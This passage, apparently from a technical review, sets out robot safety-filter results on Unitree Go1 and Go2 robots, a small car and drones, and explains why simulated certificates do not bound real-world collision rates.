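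The advantage was smaller on the second robot, a Unitree Go2. It stayed upright in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter and in 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's walking controller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the filter withstood a stronger tug, 215 newtons compared with 135.

Oh and colleagues used the same model of robot, the Go2, for a task that requires reaching a goal as well as avoiding failure. The robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay safe, although its task controller could only walk. They first learned which landing states allow the robot to remain safe on the far side, then used those states as the target of a reach-avoid problem. In 1,000 simulated runs with pushes of up to 30 newtons, the robot succeeded in 86.9% with their filter, compared with 63.3% for a filter that only required reaching the far side and 0.7% for one that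 only avoided failure, which mostly kept the robot from crossing. They also showed the real robot making the jump, but did not say how many attempts it made.

### What the simulated certificates leave out

None of the certificates behind these filters bounds the collision rate of the real machine. Lin and colleagues' level shift guarantees only that the network overestimates the grid solution by more than 49 centimetres in at most 1% of cases like those in the validation data. On the slippery floor, 18% of runs still ended in a collision. The level shift for the remote-controlled car comes from simulated rollouts. Oh and colleagues prove their theorems for exact value functions and state that the guarantees do not automatically extend to learned ones.

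The evidence for the real machines therefore comes from the trials, which are small. Even if the car's ten laps were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 26% per lap. The 50 drone flights of Li, Lee and colleagues came closer to testing a certificate directly, because each began in a certified state.

Reduced models leave out some kinds of failure. The Go1's three-variable model does not include legs, so its value function cannot predict a fall. The trials in *Shield-Loco* (2026) include phones and cables that a robot dog must not step on. One comparison filter in that paper models the dog as a unicycle, without feet, and therefore cannot distinguish stepping over a cable from stepping on it.

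Treating the missing dynamics as a disturbance also makes a filter more cautious. In the Go1 model, a disturbance of 0.5 metres per second can push a standing robot one metre within the two-second horizon. Lin and colleagues report that large disturbance estimates can make the robot stall in cluttered places, and that delays and errors in the position estimate can produce such disturbance estimates even on a normal floor.

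The small car's onboard lidar scanned only seven times a second, and its position estimates drifted severely at higher speeds. The trial therefore used motion-capture cameras, which a car on an ordinary road would not have. Computing and wireless transmission also delayed each command by about 50 milliseconds. During that delay the car travels 7.5 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second, but it would travel half a metre at the simulated top speed of 10 metres per second. The filter allowed for these errors by assuming a larger disturbance. The ten laps do not show how much each error matters, because all of them were present at once.

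Estimating the disturbance while the robot moves introduces another delay, because the program averages over two seconds. If the floor became slippery half a second ago, the Go1's newest estimate is only a quarter of the true disturbance. Lin and colleagues list this delay and disturbances larger than the estimated bound among the causes of the remaining collisions.

Other moving machines can also violate the assumptions made in training. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. The training model had the drone flying straight at constant speed, but in the trials it turned towards the robot at random moments. After one such turn into the robot's path, the robot collided with the drone when using a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, but avoided it when using the filter proposed in the paper.
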